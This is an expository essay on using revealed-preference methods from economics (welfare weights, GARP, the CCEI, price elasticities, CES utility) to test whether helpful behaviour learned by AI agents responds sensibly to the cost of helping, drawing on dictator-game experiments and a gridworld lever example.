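# Testing whether learned prosocial preferences respond sensibly to the cost of helping

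## Helping at a cost, and what choices can reveal

A prosocial preference is a disposition, shown in choices, to give up some of one's own payoff so that someone else gains. Economists and psychologists study such preferences in people, often by giving volunteers money and letting them share it with a stranger. Developers also train artificial agents to help, including characters in simulated worlds and the language models behind chat assistants. An agent that has learned to help may weigh the other's gain against its own cost, help out of habit, or react to some feature of the situation that was present in training when helping required little sacrifice. These dispositions can produce identical behavior while conditions remain the same as in training. Economists distinguish similar dispositions in people by changing the price of giving, and much of their method can be applied to machines.

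Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, describe altruistic behavior as behavior meant to benefit others, which only sometimes has a cost to the actor. Help that costs the helper nothing is weak evidence of a preference, because an agent that cared even slightly about another would give it. The cost of helping is the best payoff the helper could get without helping, minus the payoff it gets by helping. For someone who drops a neighbor at the station on the way to work, the cost is only the few minutes of the detour, because they would have driven to work anyway.

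Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) explain in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* why cost is useful to an experimenter. Someone who volunteers at a charity may want to help the community or to impress a date. Asking the volunteer may not settle which, because people lie about their motives or do not know them. An organizer could instead lengthen the shifts, or send the date to work elsewhere, and see whether the volunteer keeps coming. A volunteer who quits as soon as the date leaves was probably there to impress the date. One who stays is more likely to care about the community, though Mao and colleagues caution that this person may simply be insensitive to costs of every kind.

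Psychologists put a number on the trade between one's own payoff and another's. Call it the welfare weight, *w*: how much one unit of the other's payoff counts for the helper, in units of its own. The helper then values an outcome at

own payoff + *w* × other's payoff.

When *w* = 1, the agent values both payoffs equally. When *w* = 0, it ignores the other's payoff, and when *w* is negative, it would give up some of its own payoff to harm the other. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) uses the same formula and gives an example in which Alice can take $5 for herself or let Bob have $10. Bob's $10 is worth 10*w* dollars to Alice, so she gives if *w* is above 0.5 and keeps the money if it is below. In general, an agent helps when *w* is greater than the cost of helping divided by the other's gain. This ratio is the price of giving, or how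 much of its own payoff the agent gives up for each unit the other receives.

A single choice shows only whether the weight is above or below one threshold. Qi and colleagues point out that someone who refuses to hand over a coat on a cold night may value their own warmth slightly more than the other person's, or may want the other person to be cold. A series of choices narrows the range. In *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others*, Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues (2023) gave students sets of ten hypothetical decisions. In one set, students chose between $75 for a friend and an amount for themselves that ranged from $109 down. A student who keeps $109 but passes up $94 and every smaller amount has a weight between about 1.25 and 1.45. Delton and colleagues record the midpoint, 1.35.

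Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what an agent values from what it chooses. If an agent picks one option when another was available, it has revealed a preference for the option it picked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, and philosophers still disagree about what a preference is. Some hold that machines have no mental states and therefore no preferences, although an observer can interpret what they do as choice. Others identify a preference by its role in producing behavior, so they can accept that a machine has one. An experimenter can test a machine's choices without settling this dispute.

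A limit on revealed preference that matters more for testing is that a finite set of choices may fit several preference orderings equally well (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026, *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*). With a trained agent, this problem starts in training, because the training data are also a finite set of choices.

### How artificial agents come to help

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the aim as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. As the agent tries different actions, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward those that brought more reward. If two policies act alike in every situation that comes up in training, they collect the same reward, so the reward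 doesn't favor either.

Researchers often do this work in gridworlds, small worlds laid out like a board game. Those in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) measure at most ten cells by ten. Each cell is empty or contains a wall or some other object. The agent moves left, right, up or down, and entering the goal cell earns 50 points and ends the episode. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave language models the grid as text, with the letter A marking the agent, and asked for one of the four moves at each turn. One run reached the goal in ten steps and scored 40, which is the goal's 50 points minus one for each step.

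*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the stages of training that make language models helpful. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which does not make it a good assistant. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling. Developers next fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good answers. They collect people's preferences between answers, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers that score well. A further round of reinforcement learning rewards answers on tasks where a program can check the result. The people who compare answers judge how good the help is, but the model does not normally have to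 give anything up to provide it, so a high rating does not show what the model would do if it did.

### A lever and three helpers

Suppose a gridworld has two agents, a helper and a partner. The helper walks to its own goal and loses 1 point for every extra step. A lever sits off this route. If the helper steps onto the lever's cell, it pulls the lever and frees the partner, who gains 10 points.

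Parts of the lever example have published precedents. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a game called Escape Room, in which an agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever and another agent can then collect 10 at a door. Agents that learned only from their own rewards never got a positive score, because none had a reason to pull the lever. Franzmeyer and colleagues built a grid in which only the helper can work a door switch, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on the switch. Their helper has no outside rewards to lose, and an agent in Escape Room always loses 1 point for a move. The lever example adds a cost that the experimenter can raise and lower.

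If the direct route to the goal takes 8 steps and the route by way of the lever takes 12, the cost of helping is 4 points and the price of giving is 0.4. The value of the goal doesn't affect the comparison, because the helper reaches it either way. Two routes between the same pair of cells on a four-move grid always differ by an even number of steps, so the possible costs are 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

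Now take three helpers.

The *weigher* has a welfare weight of 0.7. Freeing the partner is worth 7 points to it, so it pulls the lever when the cost is below 7 and otherwise walks on.

The *habitual helper* always pulls the lever.

The *cue-follower* pulls the lever whenever the lever is visible from the start. Visibility is a layout cue, a feature of the scene that may trigger helping even though it changes neither the cost nor the benefit of helping.

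Suppose the lever was visible during training exactly when the cost was 6 or less. Walls or distance might easily produce this pattern without anyone planning it. The helpers then behave as follows.

| Cost of helping | Lever visible from the start | Weigher | Habitual helper | Cue-follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | pulls | pulls | pulls |
| 4 | yes | pulls | pulls | pulls |
| 6 | yes | pulls | pulls | pulls |
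| 8 | no | walks on | pulls | walks on |
| 10 | no | walks on | pulls | walks on |

The weigher and the cue-follower match in every row. Even if the developers had correctly set the training reward to the helper's own points plus 0.7 of the partner's, both policies would earn the maximum. The habitual helper would earn slightly less, because when helping takes 8 points, it gives them up for something worth 7, so training would push somewhat against it. If training had included only the scenes where helping takes few points, all three would have earned the same.

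### Four questions for the experimenter

*Are the choices consistent?* If the partner's gain stays at 10 and the payoff from not helping is unchanged, an agent that pulls the lever at a cost of 8 but refuses at a cost of 4 has made a reversal. The choice at 8 implies a weight of at least 0.8 and the choice at 4 a weight of at most 0.4, so no single weight fits both. With enough choices, an agent is unlikely to avoid reversals by luck. Ten yes-or-no decisions can come out in 1,024 ways, and by Delton and colleagues' count, only 11 (about 1.1 percent) are perfectly consistent. When the agent picks one division out of many, economists use a more general condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

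A reversal can result from a mistake rather than from the helper's values. In one run in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, a language model miscounted which column it was in and walked into lava. A helper with the same weakness could miss a nearby lever because it miscounted, not because of the cost of helping.

Consistent choices don't show that an agent responds to the cost of helping, because an agent that always helps or never helps makes no reversals at any cost. Delton and colleagues had a related concern that people who gave every time or kept every time might not have understood the task or paid attention, so they reported their main results both with and without them. For an artificial agent, the experimenter has to raise the cost far enough that a helper with any plausible weight on the recipient's welfare would stop.

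*Is the response the right size?* An agent's break point is the cost above which it stops helping. Agents with break points of 2 and 40 both respond to cost, so judging whether a break point is right requires a standard from outside the choices, such as the weight the developers meant the agent to give its partner's gain. If that weight is 0.7, the break point should be 7 when the partner gains 10, and 14 when the partner gains 20. Where an agent can choose how much to give, economists measure the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in giving divided by the percentage change in its cost.

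Measuring a weight precisely takes many choices. The table above would look the same for a weigher with any weight between 0.6 and 0.8. Qi and colleagues calculate that if a weight lies between −2 and 3, finding it to within 0.5 takes nine yes-or-no choices, and to within 0.1 takes 49.

The weigher and the cue-follower first behave differently when the layout changes but the costs don't. If a wall hides a lever that costs 4 without lengthening the detour, the weigher still pulls the lever and the cue-follower walks past. If a lever that costs 10 is in plain view, the cue-follower pulls it and the weigher walks past. An experimenter who varies cost and visibility independently will see this difference quickly, but no number of scenes like those in training will reveal it.

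No published study appears to have tested the same agent on all four questions. The full test combines pieces that economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers developed separately.

A simpler measure would be to count how often the agent helps. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 scenes, 20 at each cost in the table. The weigher and the cue-follower each help 60 times. An agent that ignores the scene and helps at random with a probability of 60 percent will also help about 60 times, and one that refuses at costs of 2 and 4 but helps at 6, 8 and 10 will help exactly 60 times. A total of 60 therefore doesn't show whether the agent's choices contain reversals, whether they respond to cost, or whether a layout cue fully determines them. The total doesn't measure the size of the response either, because it depends on which scenes the experimenter included. If 90 of the scenes, instead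 of 60, had costs low enough for the weigher to help, it would help 90 times without having changed. The habitual helper gets the top score of 100, which rules out reversals only because its answer never varies.

Counting people's choices at only one price of giving misleads in the same way. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 students divide tokens with an anonymous other student, and varied the price of giving by changing how much a token was worth to each of them. Eleven students always gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them, even if that meant keeping none. When a token was worth the same to both, six of the eleven kept everything, as the 40 purely selfish students did, so only their choices at other prices distinguished the two groups.

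## Testing whether giving is consistent

In a standard dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. The divider gives up one dollar for each dollar the other person receives, so the price of giving is always 1. In Andreoni and Miller's version, the price varied from question to question. One question offered 60 tokens, worth 1 point each if the student kept them and 2 points each if the student passed them on, so the price of giving was 0.5. Each point was worth 10 cents. Students in the first four sessions answered eight such questions, at prices from 1/3 to 3. Those in a fifth session answered eleven, at prices from 1/4 to 4. Afterwards the experimenters drew one decision at random and carried it out.

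Each way of dividing the tokens leads to a pair of payoffs, written (own, other's), which economists call a bundle. The budget is the set of bundles a student can reach. In one question, 40 tokens were worth 3 points each to keep or 1 to pass. Keeping everything gives (120, 0), passing everything gives (0, 40), and the other divisions lie on the straight line between these two points:

own payoff + 3 × other's payoff = 120.

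The 3 in this equation is the price of giving. In another question, a token was instead worth 1 point to keep or 3 to pass. The line is then 3 × own payoff + other's payoff = 120, and the price of giving is 1/3.

### A contradiction between two choices

Suppose an agent facing both of these budgets passes 36 of its 40 tokens when giving is expensive, reaching (12, 36), but only 4 when giving is cheap, reaching (36, 12).

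On the expensive budget, the agent chose (12, 36), although it could have reached (36, 12) by keeping 12 tokens and passing 12, with 16 left over. On the cheap budget, it chose (36, 12), although the same split would have given (12, 36), again with 16 left over. The table gives these costs in the units of the two equations above.

| Budget | Cost of (12, 36) | Cost of (36, 12) | Amount available |
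|---|---|---|---|
| Giving is expensive: own + 3 × other's | 120 (chosen) | 72 | 120 |
| Giving is cheap: 3 × own + other's | 72 | 120 (chosen) | 120 |

No welfare weight explains both choices. Nor does any other way of valuing the two payoffs, as long as more is better.

An agent can pass more tokens when giving is expensive and still be consistent. Someone who wants equal payoffs passes 30 tokens on the expensive budget and 10 on the cheap one, reaching (30, 30) both times, which is where the two budget lines cross. The choices contradict each other only if the agent passes at least 30 tokens when giving is expensive and at most 10 when it is cheap, and at least one of the choices is not the equal split.

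### The axioms

Economists have a vocabulary for such contradictions. Bundle A is *directly revealed preferred* to bundle B if the agent chose A when it could have afforded B. The preference is *strict* if B lay strictly inside the budget, so that the agent could have had B and something more. A is *indirectly revealed preferred* to B if a chain of direct preferences leads from A to B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the main consistency conditions from Samuelson in 1938 through Hendrik Houthakker in 1950 to Hal Varian's testing procedures of 1982:

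- The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP): if A is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle B, then B is not directly revealed preferred to A.
- The strong axiom (SARP): if A is revealed preferred to a different bundle B, even through a chain, then B is not directly revealed preferred to A.
- The generalized axiom (GARP): if A is revealed preferred to B, even through a chain, then the agent never chose B when A lay strictly inside the budget.

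GARP, unlike SARP, allows indifference. Suppose an agent with a welfare weight of 1 has 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to either person. Every division adds up to 60 points, so the agent has no reason to favor one over another. It may keep everything on one occasion and pass everything on the next. Each bundle was available when the agent chose the other, so WARP and SARP both fail. Neither bundle was strictly inside the budget, so GARP holds.

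When only two payoffs are at stake, checking chains of choices doesn't change whether an agent passes, because any inconsistency already appears as a contradiction between two choices (Crawford and Tian, 2026, *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*). With three or more payoffs, an agent can choose A over B, B over C and C over A without any two of those choices contradicting each other. Someone dividing money among three people in a dictator game can make this mistake.

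### Afriat's theorem

If an agent's choices violate GARP, no utility function in which more is better can explain them, because the chain would require A to be at least as good as B and the last choice would require B to be better than A. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the modern version, which is that if a finite set of choices from such budgets satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function gives every chosen bundle the highest utility available within its budget. "Strictly increasing" means that more for either person is better. Some condition like this is necessary, because a utility function that gives every bundle the same value would make any choice a best choice.

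The theorem comes with a recipe for building the function. For each decision *t*, the experimenter looks for a number *u*ₜ, the utility of the bundle the agent chose, and a positive number λₜ, which says how much utility a slightly larger budget would have added. For every pair of decisions *s* and *t*, the numbers must satisfy

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle *s* at the prices of decision *t* − budget at *t*).

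If bundle *s* would have left part of the budget unspent at *t*, the bracket is negative and *s* must have lower utility than the bundle chosen at *t*. In the example above, the bracket is 72 − 120 = −48 in both directions, so *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 48λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 48λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 48(λ₁ + λ₂) ≤ 0, which is impossible when both λs are positive. When the choices satisfy GARP, there are utilities and positive λs that satisfy all the inequalities, and the utility of any bundle can be set to the smallest value of the right-hand side across the decisions.

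The theorem does not require the chooser to be a person, though economists devised it for shoppers. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) applies it to a radar that adapts its signals to what it detects. An observer varies the conditions, records how the radar responds, and checks whether some utility function fits the responses.

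The fitted function is one of many that fit any finite set of choices, and Krishnamurthy points out that any function that ranks bundles in the same order would fit equally well. For example, if an agent keeps every token at prices down to 1/4, welfare weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 all fit its choices. Finding a function that fits also doesn't show how the agent makes its choices, so a radar or a person may pass the test without calculating such a function.

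Ordinary budgets also cannot reveal spite, because a spiteful student keeps all the tokens, just as a selfish one does. Andreoni and Miller therefore gave students in the last session a different task, in which the division of points was fixed and the student chose how much each point was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. If the student had 10 points and the other person had 130, choosing 6 cents instead of 10 reduced the student's payoff from $1 to $0.60 and the other person's from $13 to $7.80. Andreoni and Miller found that 23 percent of subjects did not always prefer a bigger payoff for both people.

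### Computing the test and the CCEI

The whole test runs on a table of prices and choices:

1. For each pair of decisions *t* and *s*, calculate what bundle *s* would have cost at the prices of decision *t*. If it costs no more than the budget at *t*, draw a link from *t* to *s*. If it costs less, mark the link as strict.
2. Close the links over chains. Whenever one link runs from *r* to *s* and another from *s* to *t*, add a link from *r* to *t*, and continue until there is nothing to add.
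3. Look for a pair in which a chain leads from *t* to *s* and a strict direct link leads back from *s* to *t*. If there is one, GARP fails.
4. To measure how badly it fails, multiply every budget in step 1 by a fraction *e* below 1 and repeat. Smaller budgets mean fewer links, so at some point the contradictions disappear.

The critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which no violations remain. A binary search finds it quickly by testing the midpoint of the range that must contain the answer, discarding the half that the result rules out, and repeating. According to Krishnamurthy, the number of operations in Warshall's algorithm, a standard method for step 2, is proportional to the cube of the number of decisions. For 50 decisions, that is on the order of 125,000 operations, which a computer completes almost instantly.

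In the example, each link has a cost of 72 on a budget of 120. Both links are strict when 120*e* is more than 72. At *e* = 0.6 they become ties, which removes the violation, so the CCEI is 0.6. *The Distributional Preferences of Americans* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2014) interprets the gap between the CCEI and 1 as an upper bound on the share of income that a person wastes through inconsistent choices. Here the bound is 40 percent, which matches the 16 tokens out of 40 that the agent could have saved each time.

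*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) calls the CCEI the most common measure in applied work, but adds that its motivation is not always well understood. Because the CCEI is a single number, it doesn't show which choices are inconsistent. An alternative index measures the largest share of choices that are consistent with one another, but it takes far more computation. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give an exact and efficient algorithm for the CCEI, and prove that no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the alternative index in general unless P = NP.

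The CCEI can also equal 1 when GARP fails. Suppose an agent splits the points equally when giving is expensive, reaching (30, 30), and passes 4 tokens when giving is cheap, reaching (36, 12). On the expensive budget it could have chosen (36, 12) and had money left over, so it strictly prefers (30, 30). On the cheap budget (30, 30) costs exactly 120, so the agent could just afford it when it chose (36, 12). These choices violate GARP, but shrinking the cheap budget by any amount makes (30, 30) unaffordable and removes the violation. Andrews (2026) proves in *Revealed Rationality* that such ties almost never occur if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget on each decision, without reference to the others. Without such ties, the CCEI is 1 exactly when GARP holds.

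Dziewulski and colleagues note that an agent that maximizes a utility function can still fail GARP when every payoff comes in whole units, because the bundle that would have been slightly better may not exist. This problem may affect simulated agents, but an experimenter can avoid it by letting at least one payoff vary continuously.

### How consistent the students were

Eighteen of Andreoni and Miller's 176 students violated at least one axiom. Fourteen of them had a CCEI of 1, which means that a tiny change in one choice would have removed every violation of GARP. Equal splits can easily produce these borderline cases in this design, because several pairs of budgets cross where both people get the same amount. The other four students scored 0.98, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.83. The CCEI has no natural cutoff, so Andreoni and Miller used Varian's suggestion of 0.95, and only three students fell below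 it.

This result is impressive only if an inconsistent student would probably have failed the test. The test's power is the probability that an agent choosing at random would fail it. With the two 40-token budgets, a random chooser gives 30 or more tokens on the expensive budget a quarter of the time and 10 or fewer on the cheap budget a quarter of the time, so it fails with probability 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6 percent. An agent that gives a random number of tokens between 11 and 29 each time never fails.

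More budgets give more chances to fail. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 random choosers and found that 78.1 percent violated the axioms on the eight budgets and 94.7 percent on the eleven. If all 176 students had chosen at random, at least about 137 should have failed. The test was therefore demanding for the group, but weaker for any single student in the first four sessions, because about one in five random choosers passes.

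Adding budgets strengthens the test only if the budget lines cross. One question offered 60 tokens and another offered 100, with each token worth 1 point to either person. These two lines are parallel, and no bundle on the larger budget's line is available under the smaller budget, so no pair of answers can conflict. When two lines cross, each has a stretch that lies inside the other budget, and the agent contradicts itself only if it chooses from both stretches. In an example by Crawford and Tian, 40/49 of all possible pairs of choices (about 82 percent) are consistent, and adding a third good raises the share to about 95 percent.

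Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of choices and under mild conditions on prices, the share of behavior that passes the consistency test approaches 100 percent as the number of goods grows. In their simulations, prices varied as much as in grocery shopping records. With ten budgets, over 90 percent of random choosers passed once there were nine goods. Even with 50 budgets, 95 percent passed with twenty goods. An experimenter who wants a strict test of helping should therefore avoid spreading the payoffs over many recipients.

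The power calculation can also mislead when people choose the ends of the budget line, where one person gets everything. An agent that keeps every token on every budget cannot fail the test, because its bundles differ only in its own payoff, and the larger of any two is not available on the budget where it chose the smaller. The same is true of an agent that passes every token. Agents that switch between the two ends can fail. For example, one that passes everything at a price of 3 and keeps everything at a price of 1/3 has a CCEI of only 1/3.

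Because many of their students kept everything, Andreoni and Miller ran a second simulation, in which each artificial chooser answered each question by picking at random from the students' answers to it. These choosers failed the test 76.4 percent of the time with eight budgets and 85.7 percent with eleven. Drawing on the students' answers made the test only slightly easier to pass.

### Fifty budgets on a screen

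Eight questions are few for judging whether one person is consistent. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, replaced the written questions with a graph. The computer drew a budget line, with the participant's payoff on one axis and the recipient's on the other, and the participant clicked on a point. This was quick enough for each of 76 Berkeley students to make 50 decisions, 3,800 in all. The computer chose each line at random from those that met at least one axis at 50 tokens or more and neither axis above 100. At the end, it picked one decision and paid it out at three tokens to the dollar.

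Participants could also waste money by clicking inside the budget line, but half of them never wasted more than one token on any choice. Fisman and colleagues treated bundles within one token of each other as the same, to allow for small mouse errors.

Only eight of the 76 students had no GARP violations, and all eight kept everything for themselves every time, so everyone who gave anything away made at least one inconsistent choice. But most violations were small, with 54 students having a CCEI above 0.90 and 41 of those above 0.95. Fisman and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers on 50 budgets for comparison. All of the simulated choosers violated GARP, their average CCEI was 0.60, and only 12 scored above 0.90.

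When the random choosers faced only eight budgets, their average CCEI was 0.91. A score of 0.91 is therefore strong evidence of consistency after 50 decisions but almost no evidence after eight. Scores from two experiments are comparable only if the budgets are similar or if each score appears beside the average for random choosers on the same budgets.

The published version of *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007) added an experiment in which participants divided money among three people, where longer chains of choices begin to matter. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv later ran the two-person version online with 1,002 American adults. The adults' average CCEI was 0.862, again compared with 0.60 for random choosers. About 64 percent of them scored above 0.85, compared with 3.4 percent of the random choosers. So approximately consistent giving is not limited to students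 at selective universities.

Comparing people's choices with random choices is a weak test. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv point out that it can show that people's consistency is not accidental, but cannot show that they are maximizing a utility function. They describe a more informative benchmark, in which simulated people maximize a utility function but make mistakes, and mistakes that lose more utility are less likely. The experimenter can vary the rate of mistakes to see how much error a given CCEI corresponds to.

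### Rules that pass without any attention to price

Never giving and always giving everything pass GARP on any set of budgets, just as never helping and always helping produce no reversals.

An agent can also pass the test, less obviously, by giving away a fixed share of its tokens. An agent that always gives away half reaches (60, 20) and (20, 60) on the two 40-token budgets. Each bundle would cost 200 at the other budget's prices, which is more than the 120 available. Neither bundle was therefore affordable when the agent chose the other, so the two choices don't contradict each other.

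The same holds for all budgets, because a utility function exists that this rule maximizes: own payoff multiplied by the other's payoff. If the agent passes *n* of 40 tokens, that product is

(value of a kept token × value of a passed token) × (40 − *n*) × *n*.

The token values multiply the whole expression, so it is always largest at *n* = 20. Different weights on the two payoffs give other fixed shares. Economists call preferences of this form Cobb-Douglas, and Fisman and colleagues found five students whose choices fit them.

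An agent could therefore get a perfect score without reading what the tokens are worth. The habitual helper from the lever example is such an agent, and the test cannot distinguish its habit from a considered preference for spending half the budget on someone else.

An agent that follows a cue instead of the price may also pass GARP. Suppose budgets appear on a green background when the price of giving is below 1 and on a white background otherwise. An agent that gives everything on green and nothing on white makes exactly the same choices as an agent with a welfare weight of 1. GARP uses only prices and choices, so it can't detect that the first agent is responding to the background.

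### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes also using GARP to train models to be consistent, which was not a goal for any of the agents above. A developer would invent budget problems, have a language model answer them in a fixed role, compute the CCEI of the answers, and penalize the model by 1 − CCEI. The problems might be about groceries in one batch and retirement savings in the next. The developer doesn't have to specify the right answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the answers are with each other. Other measures, based on how much money a trader could extract from an inconsistent agent, are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump when a choice changes slightly, which makes them awkward as a training signal.

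Andrews suggests describing the same budget in several ways, so that inconsistencies caused by wording also count against the model. This would be valuable for testing an agent that responds to cues, but GARP is poorly suited to detecting such inconsistencies. If the model divides one budget differently under two descriptions, both bundles lie on the same budget line, and GARP treats the model as indifferent between them. A violation appears only when choices on other budgets show that one bundle is better.

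In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) object that the penalty might disturb training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that the CCEI is very sensitive to how the test is designed. The gap between eight and 50 random budgets supports the last point. Aguiar and Kashaev instead put consistency into the training data. They started with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts how quantities change over time. They simulated 50,000 consumers by drawing random purchases and keeping only those that left each consumer's history consistent with GARP. They then trained the model further on these histories and had it predict the choices of 154 real people in a portfolio experiment with three goods.

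Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, but the extra training cut the prediction error by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over the next five to fifteen. At ten choices ahead, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33. The experiment shows that consistent examples can teach a model something useful about how people respond to prices. Whether the model would choose consistently wasn't tested, because it only predicted other people's purchases.

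Andrews's paper is a proposal and reports no training run. Little evidence exists on how ordinary training affects consistency either. Standard training from human feedback assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that people are more likely to prefer the answer with the higher score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this assumption as stricter than GARP, but it applies to the reward model, and a language model trained against that reward model may still choose inconsistently. Newer methods relax the assumption, and the survey found no study that had run GARP tests directly on the models they produce.

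If a developer trained a helper on the penalty, a pass would be weaker evidence of stable preferences than it is for the Berkeley students. Nobody had rewarded the students for consistency, so stable preferences were a plausible explanation for a high score. A trained agent's high score can already be explained by its training. The main limitation, as Andrews states, is that a model can be fully coherent and still pursue a terrible objective. The penalty is zero for an agent that never gives, and positive for one that weighs the other's gain sensibly but makes occasional mistakes. Among the Berkeley students, selecting for a perfect record would have picked out the eight who gave nothing.

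Consistency would still be useful to an experimenter, because estimating an agent's welfare weight makes sense only if its choices roughly fit some utility function. A developer could keep some prices and some kinds of task out of training and test the agent on those. If its choices were inconsistent there, it would have learned to be consistent only on the problems it had practiced. Even if its consistency did extend to the new problems, it might still give away half its tokens at every price.

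## Measuring how giving responds to its price

An agent can be perfectly consistent and still give away half its tokens at every price, so an experimenter also needs to measure how much giving changes with the price. The usual measure is the price elasticity of giving. If it is −2, a 1 percent rise in the price reduces what the other person receives by about 2 percent.

When a price change is large, the percentage change depends on which price you start from. Going from 1 to 2 is a rise of 100 percent, but going back is a fall of 50 percent. Logarithms avoid this problem, so the elasticity between two prices is defined as the change in the logarithm of what the other receives, divided by the change in the logarithm of the price.

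### Separating price from income

In one of Andreoni and Miller's questions, 60 tokens were worth 2 points each to keep and 1 to pass, so the price of giving was 2. The students passed 12.7 tokens on average, which gave the recipient 12.7 points. In another question the two values were swapped and the price was 0.5. The students passed 19.4 tokens, worth 38.8 points to the recipient. The elasticity between these two questions is

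log(12.7 / 38.8) / log(2 / 0.5) ≈ −0.8.

The students' income also changed with the price. Income here means the points a student would have had by keeping everything, which was 60 when the price was 0.5 and 120 when it was 2. People with more income tend to give more, so the doubling of income hid part of the effect of the price. The price effect is the response to a change in price when income stays the same, and the income effect is the response to a change in income when the price stays the same.

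The correction assumes that, at a given price, students spend the same share of their tokens on the recipient whatever their income. That share was 32 percent at a price of 0.5 and 21 percent at a price of 2. With an income of 120 and a price of 0.5, a student who spent 32 percent would have given the recipient about 77.6 points. Comparing this with the 12.7 points given at a price of 2 yields an elasticity of about −1.3.

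The students' other answers roughly support the assumption. At a price of 2, they passed 21.2 percent of 60 tokens and 20.7 percent of 75. At a price of 1, they passed 24.3 percent of 60 tokens and 23 percent of 100. Some questions offered the same income at different prices, so comparing them requires no correction. With an income of 120, the recipient got 12.7 points at a price of 2 and 8 points at a price of 3, an elasticity of −1.1. With an income of 60, the recipient got 38.8 points at a price of 0.5 and 14.6 at a price of 1, an elasticity of −1.4.

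Even when income is fixed, a higher price leaves a giver worse off, because the old division is no longer affordable. Economists sometimes remove this effect too, by imagining that the giver's income rises just enough to make up for the higher price. The remaining response to price is the compensated elasticity.

### Why ignoring the price gives −1

The amount the other person receives is

share of tokens passed × income / price.

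If its income stays the same, an agent that passes a fixed share of its tokens sacrifices the same amount at every price. Doubling the price then halves what the other person receives, so the agent's price elasticity is exactly −1. If the elasticity is below −1, as with the students' average of −1.3, the agent sacrifices less when giving becomes more expensive. If it is between −1 and 0, the agent sacrifices more, but the other person still receives less.

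An agent that ignores what its tokens are worth can therefore appear to respond to the price. An experimenter who expected such an agent to have an elasticity of 0 would measure −1 and wrongly conclude that it was weighing the cost. To detect a response to token values, the experimenter has to test whether the elasticity differs from −1, or check directly whether the share of tokens given away changes with those values.

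### A utility function with two parameters

An elasticity describes the response between particular prices. To predict choices at other prices, economists fit a utility function to the choices they have observed. Andreoni and Miller used one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

*U* = [*a* × own^ρ + (1 − *a*) × other's^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here "own" is the agent's payoff and "other's" is the other person's. The parameter *a* measures selfishness. At *a* = 1 only the agent's own payoff counts, and at *a* = 0.5 both payoffs count equally.

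The parameter ρ measures how willing the agent is to accept inequality in exchange for a larger total. At ρ = 1 the agent doesn't mind inequality, and if *a* is 0.5 it maximizes the total. As ρ falls, the agent cares more about equality. In the limit, as ρ goes to minus infinity, it cares only about the smaller of the two payoffs, so it always equalizes them. An agent that passes a fixed share of its tokens has Cobb-Douglas preferences, which lie between these extremes at ρ = 0.

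A fixed welfare weight is the special case ρ = 1, where *w* = (1 − *a*)/*a*. For other values of ρ, the weight on one more unit for the other person depends on how much each already has:

*w* = (1 − *a*)/*a* × (own / other's)^(1 − ρ)

Suppose *a* = 0.5 and ρ = 0. If the agent has 90 points and the other has 30, the agent values the other's next point three times as much as its own. If the agent has 30 and the other has 90, it values the other's next point a third as much as its own.

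The elasticity of substitution, 1/(ρ − 1), is the percentage change in the ratio of the other's payoff to the agent's own when the price of giving rises by 1 percent. It is −1 for Cobb-Douglas preferences, closer to 0 for an agent that insists on equal payoffs, and further below −1 for one that favors a larger total payoff. Many textbooks leave out the minus sign.

To estimate the parameters, the experimenter uses the share of tokens that the agent keeps at each price *p*. A CES agent keeps the share

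*A* / (*p*^*r* + *A*),

where *A* and *r* are numbers that can be converted into *a* and ρ. As an illustration, suppose an agent passes 30 of 60 tokens at a price of 1 and 20 of 60 at a price of 2. The first choice gives *A* = 1, because the agent keeps half. The second gives *r* = −1, because it keeps two-thirds. Converting these numbers gives *a* = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, so the elasticity of substitution is −2.

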